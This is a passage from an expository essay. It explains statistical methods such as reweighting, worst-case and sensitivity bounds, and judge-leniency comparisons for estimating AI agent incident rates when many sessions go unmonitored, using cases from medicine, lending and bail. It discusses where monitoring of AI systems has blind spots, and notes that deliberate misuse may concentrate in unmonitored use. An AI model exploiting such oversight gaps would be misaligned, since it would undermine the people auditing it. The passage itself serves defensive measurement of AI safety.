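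The correction assumes that doctors chose patients for biopsy using only information the analyst has on record, such as the scan result. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, compared several corrections on data from 650 patients who had a liver scan, of whom 344 had their diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The corrections gave very similar answers. This agreement suggests the calculations are sound, but it is little evidence that the answers are right, because all the methods assume that outcomes are missing at random.

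### When someone knows the probabilities

Weighting has had its best results where the analyst knows the selection probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients at a time and hid some of their outcomes in five ways. They measured a prediction model by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model's true score was 0.84. Its score appeared to be 0.68 when patients who were hard to classify were more likely to have a visible outcome, and 0.91 when easy patients were. Weighting brought the average estimate back to 0.84 in both cases.

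Corbin and colleagues wrote the simulation, though, so they knew each patient's exact probability of having their outcome observed. Weighting worked even in the two scenarios (of five) where that probability depended on the outcome itself. An analyst with real data couldn't repeat this, because she can't see whether unmonitored sessions had incidents and so can't tell how monitoring depends on incidents.

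In their second experiment, Corbin and colleagues used real hospital records to train models that predicted the results of three blood tests. They then simulated an alert that would tell doctors not to order a test whose result was predictable. If doctors obey the alert, only the tests that are hard to predict remain in the data. The models' apparent AUROC fell by up to 20%, enough that a hospital might scrap a tool that was working. Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding a small random share of the alerts, such as 5%, and giving each of those tests a weight of 20. In simulation, this recovered the true AUROC without any assumption about doctors' private reasons.

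AI companies could see the same pattern if a filter blocks the most obvious misuse before a second monitor reads the rest, because the second monitor would get the harder cases and look worse. They could also use the same remedy. A company that picks some sessions at random knows how likely each of them was to be monitored, and it can use random audits to check a weighted estimate. Most existing AI logs weren't collected this way, so analysts have to estimate the probabilities and hope that the features explain why some sessions are missing.

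### When the record omits the reason

The company's estimate of 3.4 holds if logging is missing only because the roll-out is unfinished, but it is wrong if customers whose agents handle money tend to switch logging off. The figures below show one way this could happen, and they match everything the company has on record.

| Browsing sessions | Monitored | Incidents found | Unmonitored | Incidents nobody saw |
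|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has access to money | 10,000 | 250 | 90,000 | 2,250 |
| Agent has no access to money | 90,000 | 450 | 210,000 | 1,050 |
| All browsing | 100,000 | 700 | 300,000 | 3,300 |

The agents with access to money have 25 incidents per 1,000 sessions, and the others have 5. Unmonitored browsing sessions now have 11 incidents per 1,000 instead of 7. Adding the 600 coding incidents gives a total of 4,600, so the overall rate is 4.6 per 1,000 and the unmonitored rate is 8.5. Reweighting moved the estimate of the overall rate from 2.0 to 3.4, a little over half of the way to the true rate of 4.6.

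The analyst couldn't detect this problem, because every balance check on the recorded features would still pass. Recording which sessions had access to money would fix it. Browsing sessions with access would get a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 3.33, so the weighted total for browsing would be exactly 4,000. Without that field, the analyst can still use bounds to show how far hidden differences of a given size would move the estimate.

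Researchers rarely know the missing outcomes, so it is hard to study how much of the error reweighting removes in practice. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines a case where those outcomes were known. A language model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and some researchers test this using only the questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the model GLM-5.3, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer. It did so for 50.7% of all the problems, but for 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly.

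They then pretended not to know the results for the other problems and tried to recover the 50.7% by weighting. Their only feature was the number of operations in the problem, a rough measure of difficulty. Weighting removed between 23% and 34% of the gap, depending on the model used to estimate the probabilities. Better features might have removed more, and results from arithmetic problems may not carry over to incidents. But the case shows that weighting on a sensible feature, one related to both selection and outcome, can still leave most of the error.

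Pan and Pan also derive a formula that explains why. In the terms of incident monitoring it is

monitored rate − overall rate = covariance between monitoring and incidents ÷ coverage

The covariance is positive when incidents are more common in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, and negative when they are less common. It splits into a part *between* groups of sessions with different features and a part *within* those groups. Reweighting can remove only the between-group part. For the company, that part comes from browsing being both riskier and less monitored than coding. The within-group part comes from the difference in incident rates between monitored and unmonitored browsing sessions.

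Hidden reasons for monitoring can make a model rank unmonitored cases in the wrong order, which is worse than leaving an estimate partly corrected. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that predict heart attacks and related conditions from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models on emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. Among such patients, the models were fairly good at predicting who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the models' AUROCs for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days were only 0.381 to 0.478, so patients they rated as safer tended to have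 more events.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the doctors knew beyond the ECG. Some forms of the disease, especially unstable angina, may leave the ECG normal. Doctors will usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms. Normal ECGs among tested patients therefore come disproportionately from people who are ill, and a model given only the ECG learns to associate a normal one with disease.

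Some of the drop could come from using different outcomes for the two groups, since doctors can't find a blocked artery in a patient they never test, and a cardiac event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. But two further results support the explanation that doctors chose whom to test using information the model lacked. Schubert and colleagues trained models on kinds of heart attack that usually show on an ECG, and these kept AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina scored 0.310. In a simulation where the true answer was known, the AUROC was also below chance, at 0.378. Weighting by testing probabilities estimated from the model's input didn't change it, but weighting by the true probabilities, which included the doctor's extra information, raised it to 0.638.

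The same could happen with AI logs if investigators open harmless-looking sessions only after a customer complains. Most of the harmless-looking sessions they open would then contain an incident, and an analyst who had the logs but not the complaints might conclude that harmless-looking sessions are dangerous. Recording why someone opened a case therefore helps her more than recording many extra details about the session.

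### Heckman's model

Economists have a method, set out by James Heckman in 1979, that allows for unrecorded factors affecting both whether an outcome is visible and the outcome itself. It uses one equation for visibility and another for the outcome. Each has an error term for everything the analyst didn't record, and the two errors can be correlated. If unrecorded factors that make monitoring less likely also make incidents more likely, the correlation is negative, and the model adjusts the estimate upwards.

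The correlation is hard to estimate because it involves outcomes nobody saw. The standard version assumes that the two errors follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional form of the bell curve. Under that assumption, selection curves the relationship between features and outcomes among the visible cases in a particular way, and an analyst can estimate the correlation from the amount of curvature. But the relationship might be curved for other reasons, and an analyst who relies only on this assumption treats any such curve as evidence of hidden selection. For rare incidents, the estimate also depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where there are few cases to check it against.

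The model is more credible if some variable affects monitoring and has no other connection with incidents. The installation date of the company's logging software would qualify if the company installed it on servers in a random order. Comparing sessions on servers that got the software early with sessions on servers that got it late would then provide information about selection that doesn't come from the shape of a curve. However, the data can't prove that the variable has no other connection with incidents. The installation date wouldn't qualify if the company had started with its most important customers.

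### When nobody ever monitors a kind of session

The overlap condition fails when a kind of session has no chance of being monitored. Suppose 50,000 of the company's unmonitored browsing sessions ran under contracts that forbid logging. Their monitoring probability is zero, so their weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. The other 350,000 browsing sessions get a weight of 3.5, and the weighted total for coding and browsing is 600 + 2,450 = 3,050 incidents.

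The analyst can still calculate an overall rate, but she has to guess how often the 50,000 contract sessions had incidents. If she divides 3,050 by all one million sessions, she gets 3.05 per 1,000 and assumes that the contract sessions had none. If she divides by the other 950,000, she gets 3.2 and assumes that the contract sessions had incidents at the average rate of the rest. If she leaves them in with the other browsing sessions, she gets 3.4 again and assumes that they had incidents as often as the monitored browsing sessions. Statistical software will usually return one of these numbers without a warning.

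De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that this failure is normal under selective labels, even if the analyst has every feature the decision-maker had. The decision-maker is trying to predict the outcome, so the easiest cases always get the same decision. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If judges never release them, weighting cannot show how often they would have missed a hearing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) raises a similar concern about patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. The prognosis that a model is meant to support also influences whether anyone finds out if the patient would have recovered.

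De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. They first predict the experts' decisions from the features. Where the predicted chance of a decision that reveals the outcome is below 5%, they take the experts' judgement as the outcome. For example, they treat a family that almost any child-welfare worker would screen out as one where nothing would have happened. They then use inverse-probability weights to correct for the outcomes that are still missing.

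De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on records from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which cases to investigate. The records held 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, and the experiments used only the first referral for each child. On the real data, the method made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few cases that workers would almost always screen out. It helped a great deal on a partly artificial version of the data, but the researchers had constructed that version so that every screened-out case was safe. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the experts are right, but doesn't test whether they are right.

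Experts can also be consistently wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that experts may agree because they share mistakes or biases, and that the observed data alone aren't enough to tell where the agreement comes from. They also try to work out whether a pattern of decisions comes from many experts or only one or two, since one person's habit doesn't show that experts agree.

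This second point is a serious problem for AI monitoring. If one engineer decides that a product isn't worth scanning, 100% of that product's sessions go unmonitored, which looks like perfect consistency in the data. The decision may also have nothing to do with risk. The contracts in the example forbid logging because customers wanted privacy, and Anthropic's contractor platforms went unmonitored because the company overlooked a setting. Filling in "no incident" for sessions like these would treat a privacy term or an overlooked setting as evidence of safety. The method makes more sense at the investigation gate, where several reviewers have looked at similar cases and independently dismissed them.

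Adding features makes overlap harder to achieve. An analyst who worries about hidden differences will want to split browsing by customer, permissions, task and time of day, because the missing-at-random assumption becomes more plausible as the groups get narrower. But narrower groups are also more likely to contain no monitored sessions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures how much of a system's use falls into groups with very little data. For 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code, it estimates that about 95% of the probability lies in groups with fewer than five cases. That isn't surprising in such a small sample, but even a million sessions can be spread as thinly if an analyst combines enough features.

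Analysts often cap the largest weights or drop the sessions that have them. They can also use weights that emphasize sessions with a middling chance of selection. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* reports that such weights are preferable to trimming when overlap is poor. Both approaches make the estimate steadier by changing the population it describes. The estimate then describes use that the company already monitors reasonably well, and an analyst who set out to study all use should disclose this change.

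### Rare incidents and large weights

Even when both conditions hold, a weighted estimate can be too noisy to use. The company's estimate of 3.4 per 1,000 is fairly precise because it is based on 1,200 incidents. If those incidents were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.2 to 3.6 per 1,000. For a failure a hundred times rarer, with 5 incidents in monitored coding sessions and 7 in monitored browsing sessions, the estimate would be 34 per million, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 55 per million.

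The estimate becomes much less reliable when incidents are concentrated where monitoring is thin. Suppose the company also runs 50,000 sessions in which agents have administrator rights, and monitors 50 of them at random, so each monitored session has a weight of 1,000. If the true rate is 20 incidents per 1,000 sessions, there are 1,000 incidents in this group, and the company should expect to find one. It has about a 36% chance of finding none, in which case its estimate for the group is zero and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero as well. If it finds two, it will estimate 2,000. The estimates would average 1,000 over many random samples, but the company has only one sample, so its estimate may be far off.

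Cronin and Vickers also show that a corrected sensitivity can depend on a few missed cases. In their cancer scan example, the corrected sensitivity was 57%, based on finding 5 cancers among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. It would have been 77% with 2 cancers, 87% with 1, and 100% with none. They found a real case of this in a cervical cancer test study of 435 participants, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced that to 70%. By contrast, a few more or fewer missed cases would have barely changed the corrected sensitivity in a heart-scan study that found 32.

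They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the test's true AUROC was 0.750 and 10% of participants had their diagnosis verified, mostly those with high test scores. The corrected estimates had little bias, averaging 0.758. But the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, about as imprecise as estimates from a fully verified study of 100 people. The calculated 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

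Raising coverage doesn't necessarily help. In another version, Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of participants but almost none of those with low scores, and the range was still 0.552 to 0.819. When they verified only 10% but spread the checks more evenly, the range narrowed to 0.677 to 0.820. For an AI company, a few thousand extra checks in the uses it hardly monitors could improve a weighted estimate more than another half a million in its coding product.

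## Bound the rate when unmonitored cases may differ in unknown ways

Reweighting gave the invented company an estimate of 3.4 incidents per 1,000 sessions, but that estimate relies on the assumption that unmonitored sessions go wrong as often as monitored sessions of the same kind. An analyst who can't defend this assumption can instead report a range between two *bounds*, the lowest and highest rates compatible with the data and her remaining assumptions.

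### The worst case

Charles Manski's method for missing outcomes starts with no assumptions about them. The company's overall rate is 1.2 + 0.4*r* per 1,000, where *r* is the unmonitored rate. The overall rate is 1.2 if none of the unmonitored sessions contained an incident (*r* = 0) and 401.2 if all of them did (*r* = 1,000). The company can't rule out any rate in between, because some combination of the 400,000 missing outcomes would produce it.

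With rates written as proportions, the general formulas are

lower bound = coverage × monitored rate

upper bound = coverage × monitored rate + (1 − coverage)

The width of the range is 1 − coverage, the unmonitored share, which here is 40%, or 400 per 1,000. The width doesn't depend on the number of monitored sessions, so collecting more data at the same coverage never narrows the range. Separating coding from browsing doesn't narrow it either, because the worst cases for the two kinds add up to the same total.

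Each additional percentage point of coverage narrows the range by 10 per 1,000. If OpenAI's figure of 99.9% for its internal coding traffic were a share of sessions, the range would be 1 per 1,000 wide. That is precise enough for common failures, but for sabotage that occurs in one monitored session in a million, the range would be about 1 to 1,001 per million.

The lower bound requires only an accurate count of recorded incidents, but the upper bound also requires that monitoring found every incident in the sessions it covered. If the company's monitor caught only half of them, the upper bound would rise slightly, to 402.4. If the detection rate could be anything, the upper bound would be 1,000, because every monitored session that looked clean might have contained an incident too. The calculations below assume perfect detection unless otherwise noted.

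### Assuming only a direction

Sometimes an analyst can't say how much riskier unmonitored sessions are, but has good reason to assume that they are, on average, at least as risky as monitored ones. Statisticians call this a monotone assumption. It means *r* is at least 2.0, which raises the lower bound on the overall rate from 1.2 to 2.0 and leaves the upper bound at 401.2. The assumption is easy to defend for this company because three quarters of its unmonitored sessions are browsing, and monitored browsing sessions go wrong seven times as often as monitored coding sessions.

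A stronger version makes the same assumption within each kind of session. Unmonitored coding then has at least 1.0 incident per 1,000 and unmonitored browsing at least 7.0, which raises the lower bound to 3.4, the same as the reweighted estimate. To defend this version, the analyst would need a reason to think unmonitored browsing is riskier than monitored browsing, such as evidence that customers who refuse logging also give their agents wider permissions.

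The opposite assumption narrows the range much more. If the company deliberately monitored the riskiest sessions of each kind, unmonitored sessions are at most as risky as monitored ones of the same kind, and the range is 1.2 to 3.4. The range narrows this much because the assumption excludes the far-fetched cases in which a large share of unmonitored sessions went wrong.

This is also the assumption a company would most like to make, so it needs better evidence than a statement that monitoring is "risk-based". It would help to have a selection rule written before the results were known, and some sign that the people who wrote it could recognise a risky session.

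### Between the worst case and missing at random

The missing-at-random assumption allows no difference between monitored and unmonitored sessions of the same kind, while the worst case allows any difference. *Sensitivity analysis* uses assumptions between these two extremes. The analyst limits how large the difference can be, calculates the resulting range for the rate, and repeats the calculation with other limits.

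Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set this out in a general form. For sessions with the same recorded features,

overall rate = monitored rate + unmonitored share × *δ*

where *δ* is the unmonitored rate minus the monitored rate. Setting *δ* to zero gives missing at random, and letting it take every possible value gives the worst case. One of their ways of limiting *δ* is to limit the ratio between the two rates. For instance, the analyst might assume that the unmonitored rate for each kind of session is at least a third of the monitored rate and at most three times as high.

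Reweighting gave an estimate of 2,200 incidents in the company's unmonitored sessions, 100 in coding and 2,100 in browsing. A third of that estimate is about 730, and three times it is 6,600. Adding the 1,200 incidents already found gives a total between about 1,930 and 7,800, so the overall rate is between 1.9 and 7.8 per 1,000. If the largest ratio she allows is *k*, the bounds per 1,000 are 1.2 + 2.2/*k* and 1.2 + 2.2*k*.

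| Largest ratio allowed, in either direction | Lower bound per 1,000 | Upper bound per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (missing at random) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 23.2 |
| No limit (worst case) | 1.2 | 401.2 |

In the earlier example, where customers with access to money avoid logging, unmonitored browsing has 11 incidents per 1,000 and monitored browsing has 7, a ratio of about 1.6. An analyst who allowed for a ratio of up to 2 would have included the true rate of 4.6 in her range, even without knowing that access to money affected the rate.

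If she also thinks that unmonitored sessions are no safer than monitored ones of the same kind, a ratio of 3 gives a range of 3.4 to 7.8. If the monitor might have missed up to half the incidents of each kind, she has to double the upper bound to 15.6. Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,200 independent incidents, a 95% margin at each end turns a range of 1.9 to 7.8 into about 1.8 to 8.3. More monitored sessions would reduce only that extra margin.

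A ratio can also give a badly misleading upper bound for a kind of session with no recorded incidents, because any ratio times zero is zero. The analyst can avoid this by multiplying a cautious estimate of the monitored rate instead. If 10,000 monitored sessions contained no incidents, a common rule of thumb gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the monitored rate, and a ratio of 3 raises the bound to 9 in 10,000.

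Where nobody monitored any sessions, there is no rate to multiply. Rambachan and colleagues rule this out by assuming overlap. Suppose again that 50,000 of the browsing sessions ran under contracts that forbid logging. If the analyst uses worst-case bounds for those sessions and a ratio of 3 for the others, her range is 1.8 to 56.8 per 1,000. That range is 55 per 1,000 wide, and the contract sessions account for 50 of the 55, although they make up only 5% of use.

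### Using complaints instead of a ratio

Rambachan and colleagues also describe a way to get bounds without choosing a ratio, if some other outcome is known for everyone and can serve as a proxy. In mortgage lending, the proxy might be whether an applicant defaulted on a credit card. The method assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among selected and unselected cases with the same features.

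An AI company could use customer complaints to bound the incident rate in unmonitored sessions. Suppose that in 10 of every 1,000 monitored browsing sessions, either a customer complained when there was no incident or an incident drew no complaint. Suppose also that these mismatches are equally common in unmonitored browsing sessions, and that customers complained about 8 of every 1,000 of those sessions. The unmonitored incident rate is highest if all 8 complaints were justified and all 10 mismatches were incidents without a complaint, which makes 18 incidents. It is lowest if all 8 complaints were mistaken, which leaves 2 mismatches that must be incidents without a complaint. The rate is therefore between 2 and 18 per 1,000, a range about as wide as the 2.3 to 21 that a ratio of 3 gives for browsing.

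The assumption behind this could easily fail, because customers who switch off logging may also be reluctant to tell the company what their agents were doing. Incidents without complaints would then be more common among them. But the analyst can investigate how complaints work more easily than they can investigate a ratio directly.

### The ratio that would cross a safety limit

Suppose the company has promised to keep incidents below 5 per 1,000 sessions. The reweighted estimate of 3.4 is under the limit, and the analyst wants to know how wrong it would have to be for the company to have broken its promise. Setting the upper bound equal to the limit gives

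break-even ratio = (limit − part of the rate already found) ÷ (estimated unmonitored part)

The company's break-even ratio is (5 − 1.2) ÷ 2.2, or about 1.7. The company keeps its promise as long as unmonitored sessions go wrong less than about 1.7 times as often as monitored sessions of the same kind. With a limit of 10 per 1,000, the ratio would be 4.

Whether 1.7 is plausible depends on facts about the company. One way to judge is to hide a feature the analyst does have and calculate the ratio she would have needed without it. If she hadn't known which sessions were browsing, she would have had only the overall monitored rate of 2.0. To get from there to the estimated unmonitored rate of 5.5, she would have needed a ratio of 2.75. Because 1.7 is well below that, a hidden feature that mattered much less than the distinction between coding and browsing could take the company over a limit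 of 5.

She can also examine the suspicion that unmonitored browsing agents have access to money more often than monitored ones. The monitored logs would show that browsing agents with access to money have 25 incidents per 1,000 sessions, that the others have 5, and that 10% of monitored browsing sessions have such access. If those two rates also hold in unmonitored sessions, and coding is as estimated, the company would exceed the limit of 5 once about 37% of unmonitored browsing sessions had access to money. The sales team might be able to tell her what kinds of customers lack logging. If they are mostly banks and online shops, 37% is plausible.

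Even if every unmonitored browsing session had access to money, the overall rate would be 8.8 per 1,000. On this evidence, the company could defend a claim that its rate is below 10, but not that it is below 5. Another hidden factor might still put the rate above 10.

### Limits on the decision to monitor

Older forms of sensitivity analysis instead limit how strongly a hidden factor could have affected *selection*, which here means the decision to monitor. They express this limit in terms of odds, the chance of monitoring divided by the chance of no monitoring. A browsing session has a 25% chance of being monitored, so its odds are 1 to 3.

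Paul Rosenbaum's bounds compare two cases with the same recorded features and limit the ratio between their odds of selection. The marginal sensitivity model, which Rambachan and colleagues trace to a 2006 paper by Zhiqiang Tan, compares one case's odds with the odds for all cases that share its recorded features. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain away a difference between two groups.

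| Method | Quantity it concerns | What a value of 3 means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome ratio | Unmonitored rate ÷ monitored rate, for one kind of session | Unmonitored browsing has between 2.3 and 21 incidents per 1,000 |
| Rosenbaum's bounds | One session's odds of monitoring ÷ another's, for the same kind | If one browsing session has a 25% chance of monitoring, another has between 10% and 50% |
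| Marginal sensitivity model | One session's odds of monitoring ÷ the odds for its kind as a whole | Every browsing session has between a 10% and a 50% chance of monitoring |
| E-value | A hidden factor's links with both the group and the outcome, as risk ratios | Threefold links with both could explain away an observed ratio of 1.8 |

Rambachan and colleagues show that the selection models each imply some limit on the outcome ratio. For the marginal sensitivity model, the translation is simple. By Bayes' rule, for one kind of session,

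unmonitored rate ÷ monitored rate = odds of monitoring for the whole kind ÷ odds of monitoring for sessions with an incident

So if hidden factors can change the odds by at most a factor of 3, the outcome ratio is also at most 3. For example, the 700 browsing incidents that the company's monitoring found are 10% of the total at the upper bound of 7,000 and 50% at the lower bound of 1,400. When incidents are rare, Rosenbaum's version gives almost the same result, because nearly all sessions of a given kind have no incident.

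An analyst can therefore use whichever version is easier to argue about. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes, since it can be hard to reason about what affected past decision-makers' choices. A loan, for instance, requires the bank to offer it and the applicant to accept, and an incident record involves even more decisions. But the odds version can be clearer when a single known rule determines monitoring. For example, an engineer may know that agents with payment access run mostly on servers without logging, but not whether unmonitored browsing is twice as dangerous as monitored browsing.

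The E-value has a simple formula. If one group's rate is *RR* times the other's, then

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

Monitored browsing goes wrong 7 times as often as monitored coding, which gives an E-value of about 13.5. For careless customers to explain the whole difference, they would have to be about 13.5 times as common in browsing as in coding, and have incidents about 13.5 times as often as other customers. (If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger.) Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The E-value doesn't help estimate the overall incident rate, because it concerns the cause of a difference and not the number of incidents that nobody saw.

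### Bounds on loan defaults

Rambachan and colleagues applied their outcome ratio to 372,346 personal-loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They assumed that unfunded applications, if funded, would have defaulted at least as often as funded ones with the same features, and at most *k* times as often.

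They first built credit scores under different values of *k*. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from a score that ignored hidden differences to one that allowed a ratio of up to 2 would change the lending decision for 10.1% of all applications.

They also tested whether a standard credit score was less accurate for poorer applicants. With no hidden differences, its mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups didn't overlap until the ratio reached 1.69. The gap could therefore disappear among all applicants only if applications without a loan could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones, and even then it might remain.

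Another measure, the AUROC, differed little between the groups to begin with, at 0.616 for the poorer group and 0.603 for the richer one. At a ratio of only 1.25, the ranges were 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653 respectively, which overlap almost completely. Each break-even ratio applies to one claim about one measure, so an AI company would need to calculate separate ratios for, say, deleted databases and leaked files.

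The bank's data can't show whether 1.69 is realistic, because nobody knows whether the applicants who didn't get a loan would have repaid one. In simulations, the estimated bounds were close to the true bounds. This is evidence that the calculation works, but it doesn't help an analyst choose a ratio for a bank, let alone for an AI product.

Some bounding methods don't allow for hidden differences. Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, bound the true disparity between two groups using predictions for rejected applicants. The distortion from each group is its rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected applicants. But they assume that decisions depend only on recorded features, so their bounds would not cover a judge or customer who knew something that wasn't recorded.

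### Decisions that survive the missing outcomes

Worst-case bounds are sometimes enough to choose between two rules, even when they leave the overall rate very uncertain. Suppose the company has a rule for blocking dangerous sessions and is considering a new one. The two rules classify 30,000 past sessions differently, and 25,000 of those were monitored. Among the monitored sessions, the new rule was right 16,500 times and the old one 8,500 times, a lead of 8,000. Even if the old rule was right about all 5,000 unmonitored sessions, the new rule would have made 3,000 fewer mistakes. Where the rules agree, missing outcomes don't affect this difference because both rules are right or both are wrong.

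*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops this idea for rules that affect two groups of people. A rule is on the "frontier" if no other rule improves accuracy for either group, or fairness, without making another of these three worse. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by *statistical parity*, meaning how similar the two groups' shares of positive decisions are.

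If cases could have been selected for any reason, the data only bound the rule's accuracy, because accuracy depends on missing outcomes. The data do identify the fairness measure exactly, because it depends on the rule's decisions and the recorded features, which are available for everyone. Similarly, an AI company could calculate exactly how often it blocks customers in two countries without knowing how many of those blocks were justified.

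To test whether a current rule could be on the frontier, the paper assumes that the rule decided every case with a missing outcome correctly. If another rule still does better, no set of missing outcomes could put the current rule on the frontier. The paper then constructs one replacement that is more accurate for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, and no less fair.

These are mathematical results, and the researchers are still preparing software and applications to real data. The worst-case results require some observed cases with each outcome for every combination of features, which would be hard to find for rare incidents. They also treat all mistakes as equally bad, whereas a company would normally rather block a harmless session than miss one that deletes a database.

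### Proposed bounds for AI incident databases

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes using Manski's bounds and the E-value with AI incident databases, but doesn't apply either method to one. Its aim is to establish whether failures cause harm more often when an AI system acts with less human oversight. In one short paragraph on selection bias, it gives the E-value formula and notes that the range for the true effect widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. It doesn't derive the ends of that range, and it leaves empirical testing to future work.

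Suppose a database records 400 incidents from highly automated systems and 100 from systems with close oversight, and that there are equally many deployments of each. The recorded incident rate is then 4 times as high for the highly automated systems. If half of all incidents went unreported, another 500 are missing. The true ratio would be about 0.7 (400 to 600) if all of them happened under close oversight, and 9 (900 to 100) if all of them happened in highly automated systems. The apparent effect of automation could disappear once 37.5% of all incidents went unreported, since 300 missing incidents under close oversight would make the groups equal.

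The E-value for a ratio of 4 is about 7.5, but it covers only hidden causes of the incidents. Selective recording can distort the ratio even when there are none. If incidents in highly automated systems are 4 times as likely to reach the database, perhaps because they make better news stories, the true ratio is 1. In the earlier example of the six gates, obvious incidents were about 60 times as likely to be recorded as quiet ones. An analyst who reported only the E-value would understate how easily selective recording could produce the result.

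Even the invented calculation used two numbers that public databases usually lack, the number of deployments and the share of incidents that went unreported. *Quantifying Automation Risk* calls for data on the number of deployments and suggests collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. A sample that large would reduce random error but would not correct for selective recording.

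### Wide ranges and arbitrary ratios

A range of 1.2 to 401.2 incidents per 1,000 sessions is nearly useless for deciding whether to release a product, but it can still settle some claims. If the company had advertised fewer than 1 incident per 1,000 sessions, the lower bound would prove it wrong, whatever happened in the unmonitored sessions. The range is wide because nobody recorded what happened in those sessions, not because of the method. A single figure of 3.4 rests on the same data plus an assumption, and reporting it without the range hides how much it depends on that assumption.

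Bounds also show where better data would help most. With a ratio of 3, the company's range is 5.9 per 1,000 wide, and unmonitored browsing accounts for 5.6 of that, so learning more about unmonitored coding would barely narrow the range. Random differences in who gets monitored, or a random sample of unmonitored sessions, could replace some of the assumptions with evidence.

The opposite complaint is that the analyst can get any range she likes by choosing the ratio. This is a fair criticism of a report that gives one ratio without explaining it, but it applies just as much to the reweighted estimate, which uses a ratio of exactly 1. Publishing the whole table and the break-even ratio leaves less room for manipulation, because a reader who thinks 3 is too low can look up 5. The analyst should also choose her preferred ratio before she sees whether the company passes.

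Comparisons with recorded features, such as the 2.75 for leaving out the kind of session, make the choice less arbitrary but can give false confidence. They work best for accidents, where whatever makes a session dangerous is probably only weakly related to whether it is monitored. People who plan to misuse an AI system may seek out unmonitored use, so the ratio for deliberate misuse could be in the hundreds, and nothing in the monitored sessions would suggest a number that high.

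## Use differences in how strictly cases are investigated

An analyst can narrow these bounds without choosing a ratio if several reviewers handle similar cases and some investigate more than others. Suppose one reviewer opens half of her flagged sessions, and a colleague with a similar pile opens four fifths of his. His results then include sessions of the kind she left unopened. The comparison works only if the two piles are alike, and the best reason to believe they are is that the sessions were assigned at random.

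Economists call the choice of reviewer an *instrument*. It serves the same purpose as the randomly ordered installation dates that would make Heckman's model more credible. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a general method on this idea and cites studies from as early as 2006 that used judge assignment as an instrument.

### The contraction method

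The best-known version of this approach for selective labels is contraction, from *The Selective Labels Problem*. It tests whether a predictive model would choose better than a human decision-maker. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of its judges. The most lenient judge releases 900 of hers. A stricter judge releases 700, and 105 of them fail to appear in court. The method has four steps.

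1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows whether each of them came back.
2. Use the model to rank the 900 by risk, from what was on file before the hearing.
3. Treat the 200 riskiest as if the judge had jailed them, which leaves 700.
4. Count the failures among those 700 and compare the total with the stricter judge's 105.

If the count is 84, combining the lenient judge's decisions with the model's would have released as many people as the stricter judge did, with 21 fewer missed hearings. The method only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known, so it doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. It therefore works even when judges act on information missing from the files.

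The comparison requires random assignment, since otherwise the lenient judge might have had safer defendants. It also can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%. The 84 is the result for the judge and model combined, because the model alone might have released some of the 100 people she jailed, and their outcomes are missing. The estimate is therefore more reliable when the most lenient judge has decided many cases, released nearly everyone, and jailed people whom the model would have jailed too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a "heuristic" for this sort of reason and sets out formal conditions instead.

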